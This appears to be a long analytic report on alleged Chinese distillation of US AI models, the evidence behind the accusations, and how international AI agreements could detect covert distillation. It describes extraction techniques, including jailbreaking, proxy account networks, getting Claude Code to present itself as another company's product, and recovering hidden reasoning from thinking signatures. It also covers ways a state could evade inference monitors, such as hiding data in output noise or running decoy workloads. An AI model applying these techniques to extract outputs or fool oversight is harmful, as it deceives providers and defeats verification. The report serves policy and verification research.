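Published papers have been the most informative source about open-weight teachers so far. DeepSeek listed its datasets and results, and Cursor eventually described what it had done with Kimi. Both had commercial and scientific reasons to publish, and neither had to fear breaching a licence. A covert programme has no such reasons to publish, so the absence of papers is almost no evidence that a state isn't distilling.

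The remaining way to detect such training is through insiders, who sometimes talk even when their employer may have broken no rule, as Bloomberg's sources did about Meta. But Meta's effort was part of a large commercial project, whereas fine-tuning an existing model on a few billion tokens might need only a handful of engineers. A government can choose them for their discretion and punish them severely if they talk.

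## Unreleased evidence and the credibility of the accusations

When a lab distils a closed model such as Claude, the provider has records of the requests, but outsiders have seen almost none of them. Most of what the public knows comes from statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government. The government made its case mainly in a White House memorandum and an advisory from three security agencies.

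### The White House memorandum

Michael Kratsios signed National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4) on 23 April 2026. The think tank CNAS (2026) quotes its central finding, that "foreign entities, principally based in China" were engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. Kratsios wrote that the distillers used proxy accounts and jailbreaking (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), according to a passage reproduced in Asia Times. The Next Web reports that he committed the government to share intelligence about such campaigns with US AI companies and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable.

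Kratsios wrote that the government had "information indicating" all this. That phrase could describe an intercepted message, but it could also describe Anthropic's blog post from two months earlier. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reported that a State Department cable soon named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had accused the same three companies in February. The cable was meant partly to "lay the groundwork for potential follow-up" by the US government, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. The State Department was preparing a diplomatic campaign, so it had little reason to dwell on doubts.

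### The agencies' advisory

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published advisory AA26-251A, which is much more specific.

| Company | Period | Alleged distillation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 listed models from the same four families, including Fable 5 for Kimi K3 and GPT-4o for Kimi K2 |
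| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5, for software engineering, customer service and image creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models, for reasoning and coding in M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude and GPT-5 models, for coding and agentic work in Step 4 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for reasoning |

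The NSA, CISA and FBI also said the companies got access through proxy services, cloud platforms, and premium subscriptions that they bought in bulk and shared among developers. According to SecureWorld, the agencies singled out StepFun for pooling employee accounts and balancing sessions across them. They also wrote that MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code into operating as if it were a MiniMax product. If this worked, Claude would have called itself MiniMax in its answers, and a model trained on those answers would have been less likely to expose its source by using Claude's name.

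Outsiders can check some of these details, and a few conflict with the models' release dates. At most three of the twelve models on DeepSeek's list were on sale when it released R1 in January 2025: GPT-4, GPT-4o and what the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini". DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 later that year, so most of the other models could have contributed to an update. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, well after the period the agencies give, so either the period or the list is wrong. The error suggests that nobody compared the list with the release dates, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek.

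The Moonshot list is odd in a different way. "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" are two names for one Google model, and "Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking" is Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned on. The list also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot was free to learn from. Proxy services often sell one model under several names, so the agencies may have taken the list from a reseller's catalog or from Moonshot's own software. This is a guess, but it would mean they had a source other than the providers' logs, which would also explain how they knew which models each company had used from four competing providers.

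Their argument about cost is less convincing. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. GPT-4o's output cost $10 per million tokens in late 2024, so a billion tokens would have added only $10,000. The objection makes sense only if the true cost includes what American companies spent building the teacher models.

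The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". US intelligence analysts use "likely" to mean a probability of 55% to 80%. SecureWorld points out that the agencies inferred this awareness and gave no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* nevertheless described the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by Beijing, which is a stronger claim because a government can know what its companies are doing without encouraging it.

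The agencies attached little evidence. In their passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot, the only document they cite is DeepSeek's own technical report. A month later the same three agencies, the FBI, CISA and NSA, published *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026). That warning came with downloadable files of technical indicators, which are traces an organisation can search for in its own systems. Agencies from six other countries co-authored it, whereas only the three American agencies signed the distillation advisory. The advisory's warning signs seem general, such as a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage. They could help a provider look for distillers, but they don't help anyone check whether StepFun was one. The agencies may have published less detail about distillation because the few companies that sell frontier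 models can receive it privately, while thousands of organisations need to know a hacker's addresses.

### China's replies

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September its spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, The Next Web reported. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to technological self-reliance and told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations. The Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest reply, saying that the charges were groundless and the technique was neutral.

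Together, these replies make a reasonable argument about the burden of proof. The United States made the accusation, so it should provide the evidence, but it has published very little that a Chinese company could test. Moonshot can't show that an account belonged to somebody else if nobody tells it which account is in question. The legal objection also has some force because courts have said little about training on a model's outputs, but it doesn't cover the stolen payment cards and API keys that Anthropic says the proxy services used.

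Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, objects that the Foreign Ministry addressed none of the allegations about particular companies or how they routed their requests. This criticism applies better to the companies than to the ministry, because StepFun knows who paid for its subscriptions and the ministry may not. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web, but their silence is weak evidence against them, because a lawyer would probably advise even an innocent company to keep quiet while Congress is considering sanctions.

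### What the accusers have published

| Accusation | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on DeepSeek, 2025 and 2026 | Kinds of request, use of routers | Totals, dates, accounts, basis of attribution |
| Anthropic on three labs, February 2026 | Totals, one approximate prompt, kinds of evidence | Dates, logs, account lists, the metadata |
| Google, February 2026 | Number and aim of the prompts | Who sent them |
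| Anthropic on Alibaba, June 2026 | Totals, exact dates | Logs, account lists, basis of attribution |
| Kratsios on Kimi K3, July 2026 | Names of teacher and student | Totals, dates, any evidence |
| Anthropic on seven labs, September 2026 | Totals and periods for five labs, some account counts, techniques | Logs, account lists, basis of attribution |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Models, periods, routes | Logs, exact totals, basis of attribution |
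| OpenAI on Moonshot, September 2026 | Dates, numbers of users and requests at the peak | Moonshot's share, basis of attribution |

The accusers have usually said how much traffic they saw and sometimes when it occurred, but they have rarely explained how they identified who was responsible. Reporting more traffic doesn't make up for this, because if Anthropic had linked a set of accounts to the wrong company, its accusation would be wrong whether those accounts made 150,000 exchanges or 151 million.

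The alleged techniques are the easiest part of the accusations to check. According to Anthropic, Claude's API returns a "thinking signature" that lets Claude look up its hidden reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the signature, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text of the reasoning. A researcher with an ordinary account could have tested this method before Anthropic blocked it. A successful test would have shown that the method worked, but not who had used it.

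In the same September report, Anthropic published technical indicators for some other operations but none in the section on distillation. For a network of fake dating apps run from China, it listed web domains, a server address and the names of the apps. It also published indicators for a Russian espionage group and noted that its attribution was consistent with public reporting, so readers can compare its findings with other investigators' work.

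This is partly justified. An organisation can use a list of malicious domains to protect itself, but only Anthropic can ban a Claude account, and the home internet connections that proxy services use may belong to people who have nothing to do with distillation. These reasons don't explain why Anthropic withheld the name of MiniMax's shell company. The shell company's customers would surely want to know that MiniMax may be saving their conversations. Anthropic may have wanted to keep watching the service, or feared a lawsuit.

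### Why they keep the rest back

Publishing a detection method shows distillers how to avoid it. In February Anthropic revealed that request metadata had matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and any lab that read this could tell its employees to use details that don't match their public profiles. Distillers do adjust their methods based on what they learn. Anthropic reports that one lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would extract Claude's reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

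Privacy is also a good reason to withhold evidence, especially where proxy services mix many customers' requests. The sessions that Chinese labs passed to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. Anthropic could remove the names, but a programmer's code or an engineer's description of an internal system may still identify its owner.

A company that expects to sue may hold evidence back because publishing it would give the defendant more time to prepare an answer, and the company could be sued for defamation if it made a mistake. The government may also have human sources to protect. If an employee had described Moonshot's internal platform to the FBI, publishing the description could help Moonshot work out who the source was.

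Despite these drawbacks, publishing evidence has benefits. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan (2015), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, treat attribution as a matter of degree and argue that releasing more detail makes an accusation more credible, lets others improve the analysis and helps potential victims defend themselves. As a small example, because the agencies published the names of the models in their DeepSeek list, readers can see that one was released too late, and the agencies can correct the mistake. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its account lists for similar mistakes.

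A company can have good reasons to keep its evidence secret even when that evidence is weak. OpenAI would have the same reasons to withhold a weak network-address match as to withhold a confession, so readers can't tell from its silence which it has.

### Who gains from the accusations

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, several of which give their models away. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced in April 2026, would create a public list of entities responsible for extracting models and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. American providers would benefit if customers avoided the listed companies.

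Anthropic has also used the accusations to argue for controls on chip exports, writing in February that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. The argument is weak, at least for imitation, because a lab needs almost no computing power to collect Claude's answers and, as DeepSeek's small student models showed, little to fine-tune a model on them. Still, the argument has gained support in Washington. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* urged the White House to supplement NSTM-4 with policy on distillers' access to advanced semiconductors.

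The government has its own motives. Kratsios issued the memorandum three weeks before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, and the agencies published theirs a few weeks before the two presidents were due to discuss AI. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that the charge against Moonshot could let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open-weight models.

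Motives like these should make readers most sceptical of claims that depend on judgement, such as the agencies' conclusion that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development. The agencies based it on the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which show how hard the companies tried to get American outputs but not how much their models improved. Anthropic would find it harder to exaggerate the number of accounts in Moonshot's proxy network, which it put at 5,380, because its own staff and the authorities it briefs could catch a false number. Anthropic also admitted that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its controls and that Claude had helped someone probably linked to China's military. A company inventing a story to help its business would probably have left out such embarrassing details.

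### One body of evidence or several

Just Security presents the disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made in February 2026 as a broader pattern, but they offered little corroboration about any one accused company. Google named nobody and OpenAI's memorandum concerned DeepSeek, so only Anthropic had accused Moonshot and MiniMax. By the end of September, OpenAI had also accused people linked to Moonshot, and the agencies had named five of the seven companies in Anthropic's report.

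Some of this agreement probably rests on the same evidence. According to SecureWorld, the agencies repeated Anthropic's observation that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and they cited industry disclosures about proxy networks. Anthropic shares indicators with the authorities, who have promised to share intelligence with AI companies, so a suspicion could pass from Anthropic to the FBI and then to OpenAI, and look like independent confirmation each time.

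Even a moderate chance of copying removes most of the value of a second accusation. Let c be the probability that the agencies named a company only because Anthropic had. Assume also that, working independently, they would name a guilty company 80% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time (both figures are invented). Once Anthropic has named the company, the likelihood ratio of the agencies' accusation is:

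(c + (1 − c) × 0.8) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.1)

If c, the chance of copying, is zero, the ratio is 8, which is fairly strong evidence. The ratio falls to 3 if c is 20%, and to about 1.6 if c is 50%.

The agencies seem to have had some evidence of their own. They named StepFun, which Anthropic did not, and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic included. They also dated Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, months before the campaign Anthropic measured.

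The agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic wrote in its September report that only one distillation case involved Fable or its more restricted sister models, and the only attempt on Fable it described was Zhipu's. Moonshot may have bought Fable transcripts from a vendor, a link that Anthropic might have missed and an intelligence agency could have found. Or the agencies may have repeated Kratsios's charge without checking it. If the first explanation is right, the agencies are a valuable independent source, but if the second is right, their claim about K3 is nearly worthless. Anthropic could help by stating whether it ever found Moonshot using Fable.

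Some evidence doesn't depend on the accusers. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, collected Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how their authors distilled leading models, some with methods for avoiding detection. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents, including Jamestown's material, and found about two dozen further cases linked to the military, according to TechRadar. Anyone who reads Chinese can check these documents. They are strong evidence that Chinese military researchers train models on American outputs, but they provide little evidence about the commercial labs' accounts.

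### How a neutral reader could be convinced

An accuser could share its logs with a third party that keeps them confidential, instead of publishing them or asking for trust. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson (2019) studied the same problem with nuclear weapons. A state that learns of another's secret nuclear work may want to expose it but fear revealing its sources. Carnegie and Carson found that when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) got better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They also warned that this arrangement gives the states with the most intelligence a subtle form of influence.

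A reviewer of distillation claims could work in a similar way. It might pick 300 of the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February case at random and examine why Anthropic linked each one to a lab. If 1% or more of the links were wrong, the chance of finding no error among the 300 would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample would be good evidence that nearly all the links were right, unless they shared a weakness. For example, if Anthropic had tied a whole cluster of accounts to Moonshot through two employees' profiles, the reviewer would have to check those profiles especially carefully. The reviewer should also compare the logs with payment companies' records, which Anthropic doesn't control.

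No neutral body seems to have examined the unreleased evidence. The House committee has OpenAI's letter on file, but it is a political body that had already taken a side. US agencies receive Anthropic's findings, but a Chinese company has no reason to accept those agencies as neutral. The peer reviewers who questioned DeepSeek about R1 were more neutral, but they couldn't inspect its training data. A court could let outside lawyers and experts see confidential logs under a protective order, but none of the accusations against the Chinese labs seems to have reached court.

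An accuser can also commit to its evidence in advance by putting it in a file and publishing the file's hash, a short string of characters computed from the contents. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and if the file includes some random data, nobody can practically reconstruct it from the hash. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the model came out. That day, it could have published the hash of a file containing the account list, its reasons for suspecting MiniMax and the traces it expected to find in the finished model. After the release, a reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic had not changed its predictions to fit the results.

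Anthropic could even do this for each of the 16 million exchanges individually. It would hash each exchange, combine the hashes in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one hash was left to publish. To prove later that a particular exchange belonged to the set, it would reveal that exchange and 24 hashes, one for each round of pairing (2²⁴ is about 16.8 million), and could keep the rest secret. This would show that the record existed when the final hash was published, but not that the record is true. An accuser could also publish hashes of several contradictory files and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right, so it would have to declare each file's purpose at the start. None of the accusers appears to have published such a hash.

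Readers would have to take the least on trust if accusations rested on tests that the accused company could repeat. Alibaba, for example, could rerun a published test of Qwen and look for an innocent explanation. Outsiders' tests of R1 and Kimi K3 were inconclusive, and the companies that hold the original exchanges have published none.

The claim that Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude may be the easiest to test in this way. Some customers will have saved the answers, and Moonshot has published the parameters of several Kimi models. An investigator could run the right version of Kimi and calculate the probability it assigns to each word of a saved answer. An answer that Kimi wrote should consist mostly of high-probability words, while one that Claude wrote should contain noticeably more low-probability words. Moonshot could repeat the calculation on the same answers, and neither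 side would have to disclose its logs.

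## What the cases have in common and what they imply for detection between states

The table below compares the main disputes. Time to disclosure starts from the earliest dated activity, and the links of proof listed are those with reasonable public support.

| Case | Who found it, and from what | Time to disclosure | Links supported | Published | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2023 | A journalist, from leaked documents | Months | Access, collection, some use | Quotations | ByteDance said it had already cut back |
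| DeepSeek and OpenAI, from 2024 | Microsoft and OpenAI, from API activity | One to four months | Access, collection, perhaps use | Kinds of request | OpenAI called it "ongoing" in 2026 |
| Gemini, 2026 | Google, from prompts | Unknown | Attempted collection, nobody named | Number and aim of prompts | Google protected the reasoning |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, February 2026 | Anthropic, from metadata and prompts | Unknown | Access, collection | Totals, one sample prompt | No |
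| xAI, 2026 | Insiders, and Musk under oath | Months | Access, collection, use | Their accounts | Not when Anthropic cut it off |
| Alibaba, 2026 | Anthropic, basis unpublished | Seven weeks | Access, collection | Totals, dates | Not by July |
| Xiaomi and Zhipu, 2026 | Anthropic, basis unpublished | Three to six months | Access, collection | Totals, techniques | Unknown |
| SenseTime, 2026 | Anthropic, perhaps from code shown to Claude | Unknown | Collection, probably use | A short description | Unknown |
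| Kimi K3 and Fable, 2026 | US government, basis unpublished | Six weeks at most | None | Names of the models | Unknown |
| Moonshot and OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI, from a pattern in requests | About 12 weeks | Access, collection | Dates, peak numbers | OpenAI says so |
| Meta and Qwen, 2025 | Insiders | Unknown | Use | Anonymous accounts | Probably permitted |
| Cursor and Kimi K2.5, 2026 | A developer, from a label | A day after launch | Use | The label, Cursor's confirmation | Permitted |

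Providers mostly found evidence of access and collection. Good evidence of use nearly always came from people or documents, as with ByteDance, xAI and Meta. The most likely exception is SenseTime, whose pipeline Claude helped to write. Nobody has established what effect the training had in any of these cases.

Being caught seldom ended the activity. All three companies that Anthropic accused in February appear again in its September report. OpenAI's July case is the clearest exception, but OpenAI reported disrupting the operation, which doesn't mean that Moonshot stopped trying.

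How long a provider takes to disclose distillation is a poor guide to how quickly it noticed. Anthropic didn't describe Xiaomi's spring campaign until September, but it may have closed the accounts in April. The seven weeks for Alibaba are counted from the earliest activity reported in Anthropic's June letter, and Alibaba could have started before then without Anthropic noticing.

### Campaigns that nobody found

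The table includes only campaigns that somebody found and chose to disclose, so it gives little indication of what share of all campaigns providers catch.

The public record also over-represents campaigns that are easy to catch. Suppose ten laboratories collect answers through thousands of false accounts and another ten buy transcripts, and providers find 80% of the first group and 10% of the second (all invented figures). The public would hear about nine campaigns, eight of them using false accounts, and might conclude that nearly all distillation works this way. The other 11 campaigns, nine of them using bought transcripts, would have escaped notice.

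The same caution applies when a company reports no distillation attempts. Anthropic has observed none against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Restricting access probably makes distillation much harder. But Anthropic would also have observed no attempts if someone had collected a modest number of answers through an approved customer's account.

Two AI providers could estimate how many distillation campaigns they have both missed by checking how many of the campaigns they detected appear on both their lists. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and check how many fish in a second catch carry the mark.

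Suppose one provider finds eight campaigns and another finds six, with four in common. The first provider found four of the second's six, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all campaigns too, its eight imply a total of 12:

N ≈ (8 × 6) / 4 = 12

The two lists contain ten different campaigns between them, so about two remain unseen.

This works only if one provider finding a campaign doesn't make the other more likely to find it. That assumption fails when AI companies share information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun to do so through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. If the first provider passes on a list of network addresses and the second finds two campaigns only because of it, those two shouldn't count towards the overlap. Without them, the second provider would have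 found four campaigns, two of which the first also found, so the estimate would be (8 × 4) / 2 = 16.

| Campaigns found only through a tip | Second provider's own finds | Overlap without tips | Estimated total | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 24 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | No upper limit | Unknown |

The providers together know of the same ten campaigns in every row. Sharing tips makes their lists overlap more, and anyone who doesn't know about the tips will conclude that the providers have found nearly all the campaigns.

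Conspicuous campaigns have a similar effect, because both providers tend to catch the careless distillers and miss the careful ones. Campaigns against only one company raise the estimate instead, since the other company could not have found them. Chance also matters a lot with such small numbers. If there were 12 campaigns and the providers worked independently, they would have either three or five in common nearly half the time. Three would give an estimate of 16, and five would give about 10.

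The public accusations show how misleading the method can be. Anthropic has named seven Chinese laboratories. OpenAI has named DeepSeek and people linked to Moonshot, and both laboratories are on Anthropic's list. The formula therefore gives a total of (7 × 2) / 2 = 7, which implies that none went undetected. But US agencies have also accused StepFun of distilling both companies' models, and insiders revealed xAI's use of Claude. Providers could produce a much better estimate if they recorded whether they had found each campaign before or after receiving a tip.

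### An agreement that permits inference

Suppose two rival states agree to limit the development of new AI models but allow companies to keep selling access to existing ones. Distillers produce training data through inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Banning inference would be effective against distillation but very costly. Uren notes that the export controls on Claude Fable in June 2026 probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they stopped everyone from using the model.

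The most detailed draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². They would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip.)

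Distillation can fit under both limits. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on DeepSeek's R1 examples took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations per pass, a twelfth of the monitored threshold. Assuming each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 of them would complete a pass in about 35 hours. If inspectors treated the distillation as a separate training run, a state could do it without approval.

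How much this matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. The student in this example started from an existing base model and ended up weaker than its teacher. An agreement to prevent models stronger than today's best could allow a good deal of such copying. But if the purpose is to keep a particular state from acquiring abilities that others already have, inspectors need to find this kind of training.

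### Removing what made detection possible

Anthropic and OpenAI had several advantages in looking for distillers that a state that wants to hide training can take away. They were foreign companies with a strong motive to catch the distillers, and they could usually read the distillers' requests. The distillers also wanted those companies' models in particular, so they came back after each ban, which gave the companies another chance to identify them.

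**The state uses its own model in its own data centre.** It trains a successor on the answers of a strong model that it built before the agreement, so no foreign company receives a request. Outsiders can still see the building, its electricity use and perhaps its chips, but if the data centre also serves customers, that permitted work could explain all three. Generating the answers takes very little extra computing. A cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could generate as much text as the whole R1 dataset, 4.3 billion tokens, in about 11 seconds.

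A state could use the model of a cooperative company in its own country. The company's logs would reveal repetitive prompts and a customer from the defence ministry, but the company would not want to report them. A foreign inspector could ask for the logs but would have to trust the company not to have removed anything. There would also be billing records, and people at two organisations would know about the work. If the company instead gave the state saved conversations from its ordinary customers, even complete request logs would contain nothing unusual.

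**Buying transcripts**, as SenseTime did, leaves only ordinary users in the provider's logs. The evidence is in the sale: a payment, a file transfer or a vendor willing to talk. An intelligence service could pose as a buyer to find out what is on offer, but this wouldn't reveal who else had bought the same files.

**An open-weight teacher.** This removes both the requests and the seller. Unless the state releases the student, only insiders and documents remain.

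A state that wants the skills of the newest closed models still has to query those models or buy transcripts. The commercial experience is therefore most relevant to a state that is behind and wants to catch up, and much less relevant to a state that is ahead, which can use its own companies' models. This would make an agreement between the United States and China lopsided. American companies might notice a Chinese programme that distils Claude, but Chinese companies would have no comparable way to notice an American one.

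### What the verification proposals cover

Researchers who design verification for AI agreements have focused on large training runs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers unauthorised development and leaves the detection of unauthorised deployment to future work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also focuses on pre-training, the long initial run that produces a base model. Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring inference critical to many policy goals but difficult, because inspectors would have to know about all the inference taking place. Their most promising suggestion is to keep a model's parameters inside one data centre and watch that data centre closely. This can't work for a model that anyone can download.

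One of their methods for preventing large training runs would do little against distillation. They would divide chips into groups of, say, 128 and restrict the connections between groups. The connections could carry the text of a model's answers but not gradients, the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. But a distiller only needs to get the text out. A distiller could also train the student inside a single group, where 128 chips would finish the 35-hour pass in under five hours.

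Scher and Thiergart also discuss having a mutually trusted data centre repeat some of an operator's declared work. This would catch an operator that reported a training run as inference, but not one that used inference to write training data, because that operator would have run the declared model on the declared prompts.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains the proposal that comes closest to inspecting training data. Inspectors would confirm which models, data and code an operator had used and then test them confidentially. They could search the data from a declared training run for another model's answers, which would be direct evidence that the operator had collected and used them. No accuser in the commercial disputes is known to have had such access.

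They would still have to decide what to look for. Finding AI-written text in the training data wouldn't be enough to show a violation, because web text already contains a lot of it and a state may be allowed to train on its own model's answers. Searching for dangerous subjects wouldn't be enough either. In Anthropic's own research, distilling a frontier model could help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects.

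Baker and colleagues also limit their proposal to operations that use thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller projects. The proposal would therefore cover a programme that trains a large new model, but not one that fine-tunes an existing model on 16 chips.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to provide separate evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They think it will probably remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until much more research is done, while the layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation. That fits the disputes between companies, in which people supplied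 most of the evidence of use, although a small distillation project has few potential whistleblowers.

### Newer proposals for watching inference

A more recent proposal would make it harder for an operator to delete or rewrite its logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The devices would hash everything that passes and send only the hashes to the inspector. The inspector could later demand any of the originals, which a secure facility would check without showing them to the inspector. The design builds partly on the "digital perimeters" proposed by Harack and colleagues (2025), which commit an operator to a record of its cluster's traffic.

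If an operator misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. Inspectors could therefore trust a domestic provider's logs far more than if it had handed them over unchecked. The secure facility could also search the logs for repetitive prompts, much as Anthropic searches its own. But a distiller's requests can be accurately logged as inference. Someone has to judge whether 10,000 coding answers went to a customer or into a training set, and Cankaya and colleagues leave judgments about compliance out of their design.

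The devices also monitor only what crosses the boundary. If a state generates the answers and trains the student inside the same data centre, the dataset never reaches them. A state could also smuggle the dataset out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator could hide about 40 megabits a second in the small random variations of a large cluster's answers. At that rate, and at 17 bits per token, sending the R1 dataset would take about half an hour. A state would rarely need to do this, since it could pose as a customer and receive the answers openly.

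Power measurements can help with the narrower question of whether chips reserved for inference are secretly being used for training. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in the classifier's training data. This method might reveal the student model's training if it took place on a chip with a sensor. It can't reveal that an inference job is producing training data, because the chip does the same work however the answers are used.

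A state can also confuse such sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three methods of recognising training from a data centre's power use. All three classified five kinds of non-training work as training in at least 97% of recordings. One of the five was an ordinary inference service whose requests arrived in regular bursts. Two of the methods also missed about half the recordings of one real form of training. If a state ran harmless decoys all year, inspectors would have to investigate so many alarms that they might stop taking them seriously.

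*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable basis for rules as models gain more of their ability from computation after the main training run. Distillation already involves both, because it trains one model on outputs that another produces through inference.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the broadest review of inference monitoring and the most pessimistic about monitoring states, rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference. Commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Ansari also treats models on local hardware as a gap in coverage. Checking individual requests intrudes on users' privacy more directly than checking a training run does, so states may refuse foreign inspectors the access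 to prompts that made the commercial detections possible.

### Noticing distillation and stopping it

The disputes give optimists about detection a good deal of evidence. The distillers had money, skilled engineers and professional resellers to hide behind, yet providers still found campaigns that averaged only a few requests per account per day. Google recognised one campaign in real time, Anthropic noticed MiniMax's before the company had released its model, and OpenAI shut down another within about four weeks of the first activity it observed. Collecting answers at scale takes repeated contact with the provider, and each contact is a chance to make a mistake, so a state that depended on a rival's closed model for years would probably get caught.

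Detection may not deter distillation. Microsoft noticed suspicious activity in autumn 2024, and nearly two years later Anthropic counted over 12 million exchanges by DeepSeek in two weeks. Alibaba moved to a second pool of accounts when it lost the first. Just Security describes the companies' defences as triage, because a laboratory that gets caught faces almost no consequences.

These views are compatible because one is about noticing distillation and the other is about stopping it. An agreement between states depends mainly on noticing violations early enough to respond, which is very hard when data can be collected so quickly. At the average rate in Anthropic's June letter, Alibaba would have needed about 30 hours to collect as many examples as DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. Collection would have taken longer in practice, because some answers are useless and one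 coding session can take dozens of exchanges. Even so, a provider that notices after a month will usually be too late to keep the data from a rival.

Detection could still deter a state that expected to suffer for being caught, but the commercial cases give it little reason to expect that. In June 2026, according to a Reuters report that Uren cites, the US government had been preparing to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist. By early July it had not done so, because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.
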